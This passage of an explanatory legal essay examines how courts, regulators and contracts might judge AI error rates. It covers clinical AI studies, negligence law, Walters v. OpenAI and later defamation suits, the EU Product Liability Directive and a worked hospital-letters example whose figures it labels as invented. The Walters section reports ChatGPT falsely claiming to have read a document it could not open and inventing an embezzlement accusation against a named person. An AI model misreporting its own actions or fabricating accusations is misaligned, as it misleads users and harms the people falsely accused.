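Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. If that share held for the worst system, counting only harmful recommendations would cut its severe error rate from about 25% of cases to about 5%. Some omissions may reflect strict marking, because the graders often gave no credit for an action that the advice implied but did not state. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Still, a severe omission meant leaving out something that all three physicians had given the top rating.

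Most of these errors are not factual. Advice that omits a necessary blood test may contain no false statement and still fall short of a panel's opinion of good care. A count of false statements, such as Pieces' hallucination rate, would miss these errors.

*No-Harm-Jury* (November 2026) repeats the NOHARM results and also cites a study by Draelos and colleagues, in which four chatbots gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 questions from patients. Because that study used patients' questions and older chatbots, its range neither confirms nor contradicts the NOHARM range.

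Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers compared the plans using a score that combines both kinds of error and gives more weight to severe ones.

Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. On average they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the AI, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion, their plans would have scored higher than both their own work and GPT-5.4's. Their editing removed useful advice, even though human review of AI output is supposed to lower the error rate.

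Part of the AI's lead probably comes from thoroughness. Plans score higher when they mention everything, and busy doctors write short plans that lose points, as the lawyers' short answers did in Vals AI's test. Wu and colleagues accept that generalists may not see counselling and follow-up as their job, although the instructions asked them to cover both. Most of the cases were low-urgency outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to hospital wards.

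### The UK statement on failing to use AI

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued a legal statement on how English private law treats unintended harm caused by AI. The statement, which does not bind courts, concludes that professionals may be negligent if they use AI badly or if they fail to use it when a competent peer would have.

Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor who diagnoses without AI is not negligent in doing so as long as a responsible body of doctors still works that way, even if most now use AI. The AI's lower error rate does not change this by itself, but it may persuade doctors to adopt the tool, until no responsible body works without it.

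A court could act sooner by applying the *Bolitho* requirement that professional practice have a logical basis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999), in which a small chance of very serious harm made it illogical for a doctor not to refer a patient. An American court following the 2024 restatement would have even more freedom, because the restatement no longer treats custom as decisive.

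### The case against a duty to defer

Some scholars would give the error rate a larger legal role. Froomkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that once a machine is demonstrably better at diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of medicine. But Berz argues that a physician does not breach the duty of care merely by declining to defer to a statistically better machine.

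Berz begins from the rule, familiar from *Brady*, that a wrong answer is not in itself a breach. A tool's accuracy affects the size of the risk, but a court also weighs how serious the harm would be, what precautions cost and how useful the conduct is. A critic could answer that all of these factors favour using a tool that is cheap and much more accurate. Berz replies that adoption is not cheap, since NHS guidance lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally necessary. This is a good defence for a doctor whose hospital never bought the tool, but a weaker one for the hospital.

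A doctor also cannot have a duty to use a tool unlawfully, so a duty to use an AI device would require regulatory approval and the patient's valid consent. These conditions would probably defeat a claim today that a doctor should have used MAI-DxO, which Microsoft is only beginning to study with real patients.

Berz also argues that doctors cannot know how often a tool will be wrong on their own patients. Developers may have tested it on very different patients, and Berz cites research in which hospital prediction models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Approval marks do not offer the assurance that drug trials do. But better testing can meet this objection. For example, Wu and colleagues kept some cases private and found that systems scored about the same on those as on the published ones. A hospital could also test the tool on its own past cases.

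The most contestable premise is that the tool must be better than the particular doctor. A machine that outperforms the average physician may not outperform this one, and Berz would require proof that its superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor. But the standard of care is objective, as Berz explains, so a below-average doctor cannot use personal limitations as a defense. The law takes special knowledge into account, so exceptional skill can matter, but a doctor who claims to be better than the machine should have some record to support the claim.

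Berz supports this premise with *XYZ v Schering* (2002), a causation case in which the court struggled to decide whether group statistics could prove what caused one person's injury. But when courts decide whether conduct was careless, they routinely consider how likely harm was beforehand, and a population error rate is reasonable evidence of that.

Berz also argues that a doctor cannot have a duty to follow a recommendation that nobody can explain in clinical terms. The explanation should show, for example, which features of a scan most influenced the result, but it need not reveal the system's full workings. An opponent could say that a doctor may rationally trust a well-tested tool without knowing how it works. Berz concedes that explanations and confidence scores can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them. The argument is more persuasive when the AI's result contradicts other evidence,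 because a doctor who cannot see the basis for the result has no way to tell which is wrong.

Finally, a tool with a better average than doctors can still do worse for people with rare conditions or from groups that are scarce in the training data, though human error rates vary between groups too. A rule based on averages would sacrifice the patients the tool serves badly for everyone else's benefit. This is a strong reason to test a tool separately on each group, and to excuse a doctor who overrides it for one of those patients. It does not excuse a doctor who ignored the tool for a patient from a group in which it worked well.

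### When doctors would have to use it

Berz does accept a duty to use an AI tool if it has regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. Doctors must also have enough information about the tool's data and limits. A doctor who then declined to use it would have to explain why. A patient's refusal or evidence of bias could be a good reason, but unease alone would not.

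Berz's rule is close to the Taskforce's position, since official endorsement is good evidence of what a competent peer would do. Berz also allows that general professional use could eventually replace endorsement. The main disagreement is with Froomkin and colleagues, over whether proven superiority is enough before the profession or an official body has accepted the tool. Berz's rule gives doctors clearer notice of what the law requires, but it disadvantages patients whom a better tool would have helped while endorsement was pending, and they would usually have no claim.

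The framework may not transfer easily to the systems with the most impressive results. Berz excludes generative AI from the analysis but uses MAI-DxO, which runs on language models, as an opening example of superior performance. Methods that highlight part of a scan suit a tool that makes one prediction. A language model can write a plausible justification for its advice, but the justification may not reflect how it reached that advice.

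### Proving that the AI would have been right

A patient who establishes a duty to use AI must still prove causation, meaning that the AI would probably have avoided the misdiagnosis. Microsoft's figures help the patient. On 100 very hard cases, physicians would miss 64 and the AI 17. Even if all 17 were among the physicians' 64, the AI would get 47 of those 64 right, or 73%. On the emergency cases, the same calculation gives at least 33 of 53, or 62%. Both are above the 50% that a civil claim requires.

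The figures for real emergency patients are much less conclusive. Out of 100 cases, physicians would miss 45 and the AI 33. The AI would have caught only 12 of the physicians' 45 misses (27%) if every patient it misdiagnosed was one they also misdiagnosed, and all 45 if the two never missed the same patient. The claim would depend on how much their errors overlap, which the two averages do not show.

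A court may also be reluctant to infer from any average what would have happened to one patient. An expert could instead give the same version of the tool only the information the doctor had at the time and see what it suggests. This resembles the blinded readings that could help settle radiology cases. The expert should run the tool many times, because it can give different answers to the same question.

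### After the doctor has consulted the AI

Berz imagines a doctor who relies on an AI tool that fails to flag a brain tumour, so treatment starts too late. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable. It could be careless if the tool was not designed for that kind of patient, if it was known to give inconsistent results, or if the patient's symptoms suggested a tumour. For serious conditions, Berz suggests that an unexplained all-clear may be enough to oblige the doctor to order conventional tests.

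According to Berz, a doctor who overrules a correct AI is not automatically liable, though jurors in the radiology experiments were harsher on radiologists who did so. Good records would help because, Berz argues, a court may draw conclusions against a clinician or hospital that failed to keep information it had a duty to keep. Berz cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), in which an employer had not made the noise measurements the law required. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

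Those records would expose the behaviour that Wu and colleagues observed. Suppose a chat log shows that the AI recommended a test, the physician left it out of the plan, and the patient was harmed as a result. The patient's lawyer could show the court a dated warning. A physician who made the same omission without consulting the AI would have left no such evidence. Until competent peers routinely use these tools, physicians worried about liability have some reason not to consult them.

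## Walters v. OpenAI: judging the company that makes the AI

Someone harmed by a false AI statement may want to sue the company that built the system as well as the professional who relied on it. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case decided in May 2025, produced one of the first American rulings on such a claim. Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, and American claimants must normally prove that the publisher was at fault. The judge therefore had to consider whether OpenAI had been careless.

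### An invented embezzlement

On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a news site about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which is one side's account, describes what happened. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and pasted only a web link. This version of ChatGPT had no internet access and replied that it could not open the link.

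Riehl pasted the link again, and this time ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document and described allegations of embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. When he asked once more, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had known Walters for more than a decade and had a copy of the real complaint. He established within about 90 minutes that the story was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters typed in the same prompts but could not reproduce the error. Walters sued a month later without first asking OpenAI for a correction.

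### The three grounds of the ruling

Judge Tracie Cason ended the case without a trial for three independent reasons. The output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also had no damages to recover, since he had testified that the episode did not harm him.

Cason classed Walters as a public figure, so the First Amendment required him to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the output before Riehl read it. Cason added that Walters would have lost even under negligence, the lower standard that applies to private individuals. That part of the ruling matters more for error rates because most people are not public figures.

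### Why the negligence claim failed

In Georgia defamation law, a publisher is negligent if it uses less skill and care than members of its profession normally do. OpenAI's brief cited a Georgia decision under which the profession largely sets this standard itself, and a claimant would normally prove the standard through an expert. This puts an AI developer in much the same position as a doctor under the *Bolam* test.

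Walters called no expert. Cason wrote that Walters "identified no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher" in OpenAI's position would have used, according to the lawyer Yaron Dori. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, reported that all the major language models make this kind of error, that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce it, and that no developer could feasibly check every answer before the user sees it. Walters did not rebut any of White's claims.

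Walters's lawyer argued instead that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements", as the ABA Journal reports. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise OpenAI would be strictly liable for every false output, no matter how much care it took.

Cason was right about that. Radiologists know that they will misread some scans, but that does not make each misreading careless. A developer could still be negligent if its error rate was high and it could have lowered the rate at reasonable cost, which is the comparison in the Hand formula. Nobody gave the court an error rate or the cost of lowering it, though OpenAI's brief described its efforts. By contrast, the Texas dispute over AI-written clinical notes, which ended in a settlement, was entirely about an advertised error rate.

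ChatGPT correctly declined to open the link, then falsely claimed to have read it when Riehl pasted it again. A better-prepared claimant could have had an expert repeat this with several hundred links, count how often the model made the false claim, and estimate the cost of training it to keep refusing. The failed attempt to reproduce the error the next day showed very little, because a model that made the error one time in 20 would get two tries right about 90% of the time.

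Fennell predicted that people would judge a machine by its whole record and a human by the single accident. *Walters* partly fits this prediction, because Cason considered OpenAI's general conduct rather than how ChatGPT produced this one answer. But she had evidence only of the company's efforts, and a developer can try harder than its rivals and still have a higher error rate.

### How far a warning protects the developer

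OpenAI warned users when they signed up, in its terms of use, and in a line below the text box that read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Cason relied on these warnings in finding both that a reasonable reader would not have believed the output and that OpenAI had taken care.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if such disclaimers are enough, lawsuits of this kind will fail, because every developer can display one. The ruling can be read more narrowly, because Riehl had more than the standard notice. The system had told him that it could not open the link, he had seen it give "flat-out fictional" answers before, and he could compare its answer with the real complaint. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant has none of these advantages.

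A general warning also appears beside both true and false answers, so readers can't use it to tell which ones to doubt. The person a false answer could harm most never sees the warning. Walters had not agreed to OpenAI's terms of use in connection with Riehl's question, and a notice to Riehl gave Walters no way to protect himself.

The reputation lawyer Nataly Tedone, writing for Inforrm, adds that warnings may carry less weight as people trust AI more. A court in 2030 might find it reasonable to believe an answer that a reasonable reader in 2023 would have doubted. A developer that reduced its error rate would then make its remaining errors more believable.

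Warnings probably help a developer most when a professional relies on the AI and harms someone else as a result. A lawyer who files a case ChatGPT invented, after reading that it may be inaccurate, has little excuse, and the developer can fairly argue that it told the lawyer to check.

### Whether a market leader sets its own standard

Cason accepted evidence that OpenAI leads the industry in reducing errors. Goldman objects that the largest company in effect sets the industry standard and will therefore nearly always meet it, while smaller developers without its resources may not. AEI, a Washington think tank, published a more favourable reading, in which the ruling encourages every developer to try to reduce falsehoods. The ruling does encourage this, but a developer that only has to match its rivals' efforts has little reason to exceed them.

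In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American appeal court refused to accept industry custom as a defence. It held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although most of the industry did not supply radios. A claimant could similarly argue that all chatbot companies tolerate too many invented accusations, but would need to show a practical precaution that the companies had neglected.

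A developer's lead also has to be measured, and it may not last. In the Princeton test of legal citations, the later GPT-5.1 did worse than the best ChatGPT model of 2024. A claimant harmed by the later model could use the developer's earlier product as the benchmark, so the court would not have to decide the industry standard.

### Choi's answer: strict liability first

In *AI Malpractice*, law professor Bryan Choi (2024) asks whether courts should hold AI developers to ordinary reasonable care, a professional standard based on custom, or strict liability.

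Choi does not think that doctors and lawyers earned the professional standard through degrees or licences, since courts deferred to doctors long before medicine had its modern form. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, sets out the three factors Choi uses instead:

- whether the core of the work involves real uncertainty, so that practitioners need room for judgment
- whether some serious harm is statistically unavoidable
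- whether the service is essential to society even though its customary practices sometimes cause harm

Choi finds that AI development meets the first two, because building a model involves much trial and error and even competent work produces harmful outputs. But in 2024 it failed the third, because society could manage without AI. Choi therefore favours strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, courts should move to the professional standard where experts disagree, and to ordinary care where they can agree on a baseline.

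The choice of liability standard determines how a court would use an error rate. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day about named people and invents an accusation in one answer out of 100,000, or 100 a day. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm these accusations cause, and the rate affects only how much it pays. Under ordinary care, a jury would ask whether the developer could have cut the 100 to 10, and at what cost. Under the professional standard, the developer is compared with other competent developers, and if they all produce about 100 a day, there is probably no breach.

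By this reasoning, the court in *Walters* gave OpenAI something close to the professional standard without considering whether AI developers deserve it. The standard came from defamation law, which had developed it for newspapers and broadcasters.

Crootof shares Choi's preference for strict liability in the near term but notes that the factors depend on vague words such as "substantial" and "essential". Because a judge rather than a jury chooses the standard, an early choice could become a precedent that is hard to undo. She also suggests that courts could apply different standards to different decisions, as they do when they judge a pharmacist who dispenses the wrong drug under ordinary care. An invented criminal accusation looks more like the pharmacist's error than like a disputed judgment about how to train a model.

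In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing strict liability for defamation, at least on matters of public concern. Choi's proposal therefore suits a patient injured by a wrong dose better than it suits Walters.

Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* argues that a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it but an AI developer cannot, so developers facing strict liability might close off whole subjects. That would be a serious drawback, but not every precaution requires closing off subjects. In Riehl's case, the model only had to keep refusing a link it could not open.

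### Claims that come after a complaint

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who tracks American lawsuits over defamatory AI output, had counted nine by June 2026, according to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Charlotin's count of court cases involving AI-generated falsehoods was by then more than 100 times as high. The counts measure different things, and Charlotin's is worldwide, but users of AI evidently end up in court over its errors far more often than its makers do.

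In those two lawsuits, Sergii Grybniak alleges that AI tools from Google and X generated text stating that a federal court had found that he committed securities fraud. The SEC had accused him of fraud, but the court found only that he had sold unregistered securities, and he settled the remaining claims without admitting anything. The error is one phrase in an otherwise largely accurate summary, and a test that counted only invented events would miss it.

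In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused in July 2026 to dismiss a claim by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He lists 22 false outputs from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape and a fictitious criminal record. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it because Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas Starbuck only had to show at this stage that he could possibly win. Adams would not consider Google's disclaimers without knowing what they said and who had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

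Starbuck had complained to Google before the 22 outputs appeared, publicly in 2023 and 2024 and then in two letters to its legal department in the summer of 2025. Walters had never complained to OpenAI. Adams held that Google's alleged failure to act on the notices could support a finding of actual malice.

Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had sent falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". Adams let both allegations stand for now, because at this stage a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true. The AI's statements may well be further fabrications.

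James Keene, a former FBI operative, makes a similar complaint about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. He alleges that they described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and his amended October complaint alleges that the false statements continued long after he told Google about them (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)). None of these allegations has gone to trial.

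If these claims succeed, courts will have set a threshold that does not depend on an error rate. A developer would be allowed some errors it did not know about, but not the same error about the same person after a warning. A laboratory that ignores failed proficiency tests is in a similar position. The threshold would be harder to apply to a chatbot because its answers vary between users, so nobody can be sure a correction has worked without asking the question many times.

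### The Munich injunction

A German regional court went further in May 2026. It treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protections for search engines (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the sources Google linked to made that connection. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the results for themselves, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

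The court issued an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop but does not award damages. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careful. Google said publicly that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. Even if that is right, it was no defence, because the court was judging particular statements about particular companies. Google said it would appeal.

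### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The new EU directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It keeps strict liability for defective products and, for the first time, expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, its presentation and its ability to keep learning after release. There is no numerical limit on errors, and an older product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A known chance of error would therefore not automatically make a developer liable, as Cason worried it would under strict liability, but an error rate far above that of similar tools would be useful evidence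 of a defect.

Two features of the directive would have changed the argument in a case like *Walters*. Under its preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its internal error rates. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Claimants who face excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect can also get this presumption by showing that a defect is likely.

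Walters would still have had no claim, because the directive does not cover harm to reputation. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data, but not property used only for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. Purely financial losses do not count either, and that separates the professions:

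| AI error | Typical loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong drug dose in a clinical note | Physical injury to the patient | Yes, if the software was defective |
| A wrong earnings figure in a research report | An investor's money | No |
| An invented case in a court filing | A lost claim, legal costs | No |

Even the first row is uncertain. Under the preamble, information is not a product, and in *Krone* (2021) the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. A developer could argue that a wrong dose written by its AI is also just information. The patient would answer that the software malfunctioned when it wrote the dose. That seems the better argument, since a newspaper only carries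 advice that a person wrote. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

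## Possible definitions of an unacceptable rate, tested on one task

Regulators, courts and contracts could define an unacceptable AI error rate in at least five ways. They could set a fixed ceiling, require the AI to do no worse than people, require it to do no worse than the best available system, cap the harm its errors could do, or set no rate and require checks instead. Each rule has a precedent, and an AI can pass one and fail another.

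All the figures in this example are invented. A hospital group sends out letters containing 10,000 factual statements, such as doses, allergies, dates and addresses. Its staff would get 200 of them wrong, and 10 of those errors would be severe, such as a tenfold overdose. An AI would get 100 wrong, but 20 would be severe. To allow comparison, a severe error counts as 100 units of harm and a minor one as 1. A reviewer who checks the letters catches 70% of each kind of error.

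| Who writes the letters | Severe errors | Minor errors | Error rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 190 | 2% | 1,190 |
| AI | 20 | 80 | 1% | 2,080 |
| Staff, then review | 3 | 57 | 0.6% | 357 |
| AI, then review | 6 | 24 | 0.3% | 624 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the staff and does 75% more harm.

### A fixed ceiling

A ceiling is the easiest rule to write into a contract, because the supplier knows in advance what it has to achieve and nobody has to measure how well people do the job. The limits for American blood laboratories work this way, and so does a financial rule for food aid. Starting in fiscal 2028, a 2025 federal law will require states to pay part of the cost of food benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. That rate is a share of dollars, so a large mistake counts for more than a small one.

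*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated how AI could help states and other jurisdictions meet a target for payment errors. When staff reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target if the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, and 21 did if it flagged all of them. Adding ordinary reviews raised these numbers to 25 and 27, a larger gain than increasing the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100%.

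In the letters example, a ceiling of 1.5% on all errors would allow the AI but reject the staff, who do less harm. A ceiling of 0.5% would allow only the reviewed AI, rejecting even the reviewed staff, who do the least harm. A separate ceiling for severe errors works better. Set at 1 in 1,000, it would reject only the unreviewed AI, though the unreviewed staff would just pass.

The main objection is that someone has to pick the maximum error rate. If regulators base it on what current tools can do, it soon becomes too lenient, and a supplier that already meets it has little reason to improve.

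### No worse than people

Patients are already exposed to staff errors, so a tool that performs at least as well as staff should not leave them worse off. Parliament adopted a version of this rule for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must write principles meant to ensure that approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

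Under the draft principles, any human data used for comparison should come from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The UK government's consultation on the draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that the average driver is not the standard because the average includes people who are careless, distracted or drunk. The hospital's equivalent would be careful staff with enough time. If they made only 90 errors, the AI's 100 would fail.

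The UK government decided against a numerical safety target for automated vehicles because trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically meaningful results soon, safety varies by type of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. It instead proposed ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Britain's best-known human-parity rule will therefore probably contain no error rate. Some of these obstacles are specific to driving, though. A hospital can have an AI write 10,000 statements and compare them with patients' records before sending any letters.

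Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has proposed a numerical standard for autonomous vehicles in the United States. A manufacturer would meet its duty to design the driving software reasonably if test data showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. Geistfeld reasons that one operating system in effect drives the whole fleet, so a court should judge it on the fleet's data, whatever happened in a particular crash. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and could do so by disclosing the insurance premium.

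The AI in the example makes exactly half as many errors as the staff, so it would just pass a test based on total errors. However, it makes twice as many severe errors as they do.

Geistfeld now leads an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld suggested that courts could hold AI agents that replace human labour to the standard of a reasonably careful person. A court would compare the agent's behaviour with what such a person would have done, without needing to know how the model works. Geistfeld offered this as a first approximation that may need exceptions.

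Critics say that a standard of human parity accepts harm that technology could prevent. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the campaign group Families for Safe Streets compared this standard to approving a seat belt because it works as well as no seat belt. In *Safety First, Always*, the group proposes that before full commercial use, self-driving vehicles must cut deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold on average and do no worse than people in any single operating environment.

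The ban on doing worse anywhere works well for the letters if each level of severity counts as its own environment. The AI then fails because it makes more errors at the severe level than the staff, and nobody has to agree on weights. The tenfold requirement works less well. The reviewed AI does 624 units of harm, far more than a tenth of the staff's 1,190, so the hospital would have to keep using its unreviewed staff, who do more harm, until something much better arrived. Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework and endorses it, acknowledges this kind of objection in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026). He cites a 2017 RAND model in which waiting for nearly perfect vehicles led to more deaths than deploying somewhat better ones early. The framework addresses this by allowing supervised pilots of vehicles that are two or four times safer than people.

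Miller also argues that the tenfold bar is realistic because Waymo already meets it. Waymo's reported figures meet the bar for serious-injury crashes but not for injury crashes overall. It reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, about a 17-fold reduction, but 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds, less than a sixfold reduction.

Miller's main reservation is that rare harms are hard to measure in a single environment, and this is also true of the letters. They contained only 30 severe errors, 20 by the AI and 10 by the staff. If the AI and the staff made severe errors at the same underlying rate, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. A supplier could fairly call the AI's worse record on severe errors unproven, although its better overall record is beyond doubt.

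A fair comparison also has to apply the same review to the AI's work and the staff's work. The AI with review does less harm than staff without review, but more harm than staff with it. A supplier that compares its product's reviewed output with people's unreviewed first drafts is measuring the value of the review.

### No worse than the best available system

A tool can outperform people and still be much worse than it needs to be. Suppose a rival AI makes 120 errors in the same letters, but only 8 are severe. Its harm is 912, less than half of the original AI's 2,080, and it makes fewer errors of both kinds than the staff.

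A rule that measured every developer against the best system would encourage developers to compete on safety. Geistfeld hopes for a similar effect from the California and New York laws that make large developers disclose their safety measures. If courts can see what different companies do, they could use that information to encourage a "race to the top".

The closest precedent is American law on badly designed products. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement replaced strict liability for design defects with a test that, much like negligence, weighs a product's risk against its usefulness. The claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and a safer competing product already on sale is good evidence for this. But the manufacturer can still win if the alternative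 was too expensive or less useful, so the law does not require the best available design.

If the standard required the best available system, every developer except the leader would be in breach, and the leader might change every few weeks. The hospital would have to test a new system and retrain its staff each time, which could itself cause errors. People would also disagree about which system was best, because the original AI makes fewer errors than its rival, 100 against 120, but the rival's errors cause less harm.

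### A cap on weighted harm

A cap on harm directly limits what patients care about. The test for laboratory staff who read Pap smears already takes off extra points for calling a dangerous lesion normal. In the example, the hospital could cap harm at the staff's level of 1,190. The original AI would then pass only with review, while the rival would pass without it.

The result depends on the weights. If a severe error counts as *w* minor ones, the staff's harm is 10*w* + 190 and the AI's is 20*w* + 80. The two are equal when *w* is 11.

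| Weight of a severe error | Staff | AI | AI, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 240 | 180 | 54 |
| 11 | 300 | 300 | 90 |
| 100 | 1,190 | 2,080 | 624 |
| 1,000 | 10,190 | 20,080 | 6,024 |

The staff are safer than the AI if a severe error is more than 11 times as bad as a minor one, and the AI is safer if it is less than 11 times as bad. A hospital choosing between them therefore only has to decide whether the ratio is above 11, not its exact value. Almost everyone would say that a tenfold overdose is more than 11 times as bad as a wrong street number. The reviewed AI is safer than unreviewed staff however the two kinds of error are weighted, because it makes fewer of both.

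In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) recommends reporting this kind of break-even figure instead of deciding for readers how heavily errors should count, so that they can judge by their own stakes. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

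Some severity scales set a weight without anyone noticing. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study, physicians rated errors in AI-written notes from 0 to 5 by the harm they could do if left uncorrected. The scale is reasonable for describing one error, but adding up the scores would treat the worst error as only five times as bad as one rated 1. At that weight, the AI looks safer than the staff.

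The main objection is that whoever assigns the weights and labels can decide the result. If the supplier persuaded the graders to relabel nine of the AI's 20 severe errors as minor, the AI's harm would fall to 1,189, one unit below the staff's. Graders without a written rubric disagree widely enough for that to happen in good faith. Because the supplier benefits from mild labels, the hospital, or better still a body that includes patients, should set the rubric before the test. Insurers could provide a useful check, since they lose money if they misjudge the harm.

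### Required checks and no rate

Under the last option, the law would require someone to check the output, and a court would ask only whether that happened. This avoids sampling, marking guides and weights. FINRA's mandatory review of retail research reports and the rule that lawyers must look up the cases they cite are both precedents. Evidence of a check is also easy for a jury to understand.

But a hospital can comply with a rule like this however well or badly its check works. If the hospital's reviewer caught only 10% of errors, the AI's letters would still do 1,872 units of harm, and the hospital would have complied. At the original weights, the reviewer has to catch at least 43% of each kind of error for the AI's letters to be as safe as the staff's.

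A tool's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One likely reason is that some systems' mistakes are easier to predict, so reviewers know where to look.

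### When skipping the review is negligent

The Hand formula helps show how much checking the law might require. It comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier without a good excuse. If he had been aboard, he could have called two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

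Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. He wrote that there could be no general rule about when a barge needs an attendant, because the risk changes with the weather and the crowding of the harbour. The same reasoning counts against a single acceptable error rate for every use of AI.

To apply the formula to the letters, suppose each unit of harm costs $10, so a severe error costs $1,000, and a reviewer costs $100 an hour. Reviewing everything prevents 70% of the AI's 2,080 units of harm, which is worth $14,560. Suppose also that all 20 severe errors are in 2,000 statements about doses and allergies.

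| Review | Cost | Harm prevented | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 statements, 30 seconds each | $8,333 | $14,560 | Yes |
| All 10,000 statements, 2 minutes each | $33,333 | $14,560 | No |
| Only the 2,000 doses and allergies, 2 minutes each | $6,667 | at least $14,000 | Yes |

The calculation does not include how the AI compares with people. The AI makes half as many errors as the staff, but a hospital that skipped the 30-second review would still be careless. Matching human accuracy is therefore a weak defence for a user who had an easy way to catch the errors.

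If checking takes two minutes per statement, the formula no longer requires checking every statement, but it still requires checking the doses and allergies. Checking the other 8,000 statements would cost $26,667 and prevent at most $560 of harm.

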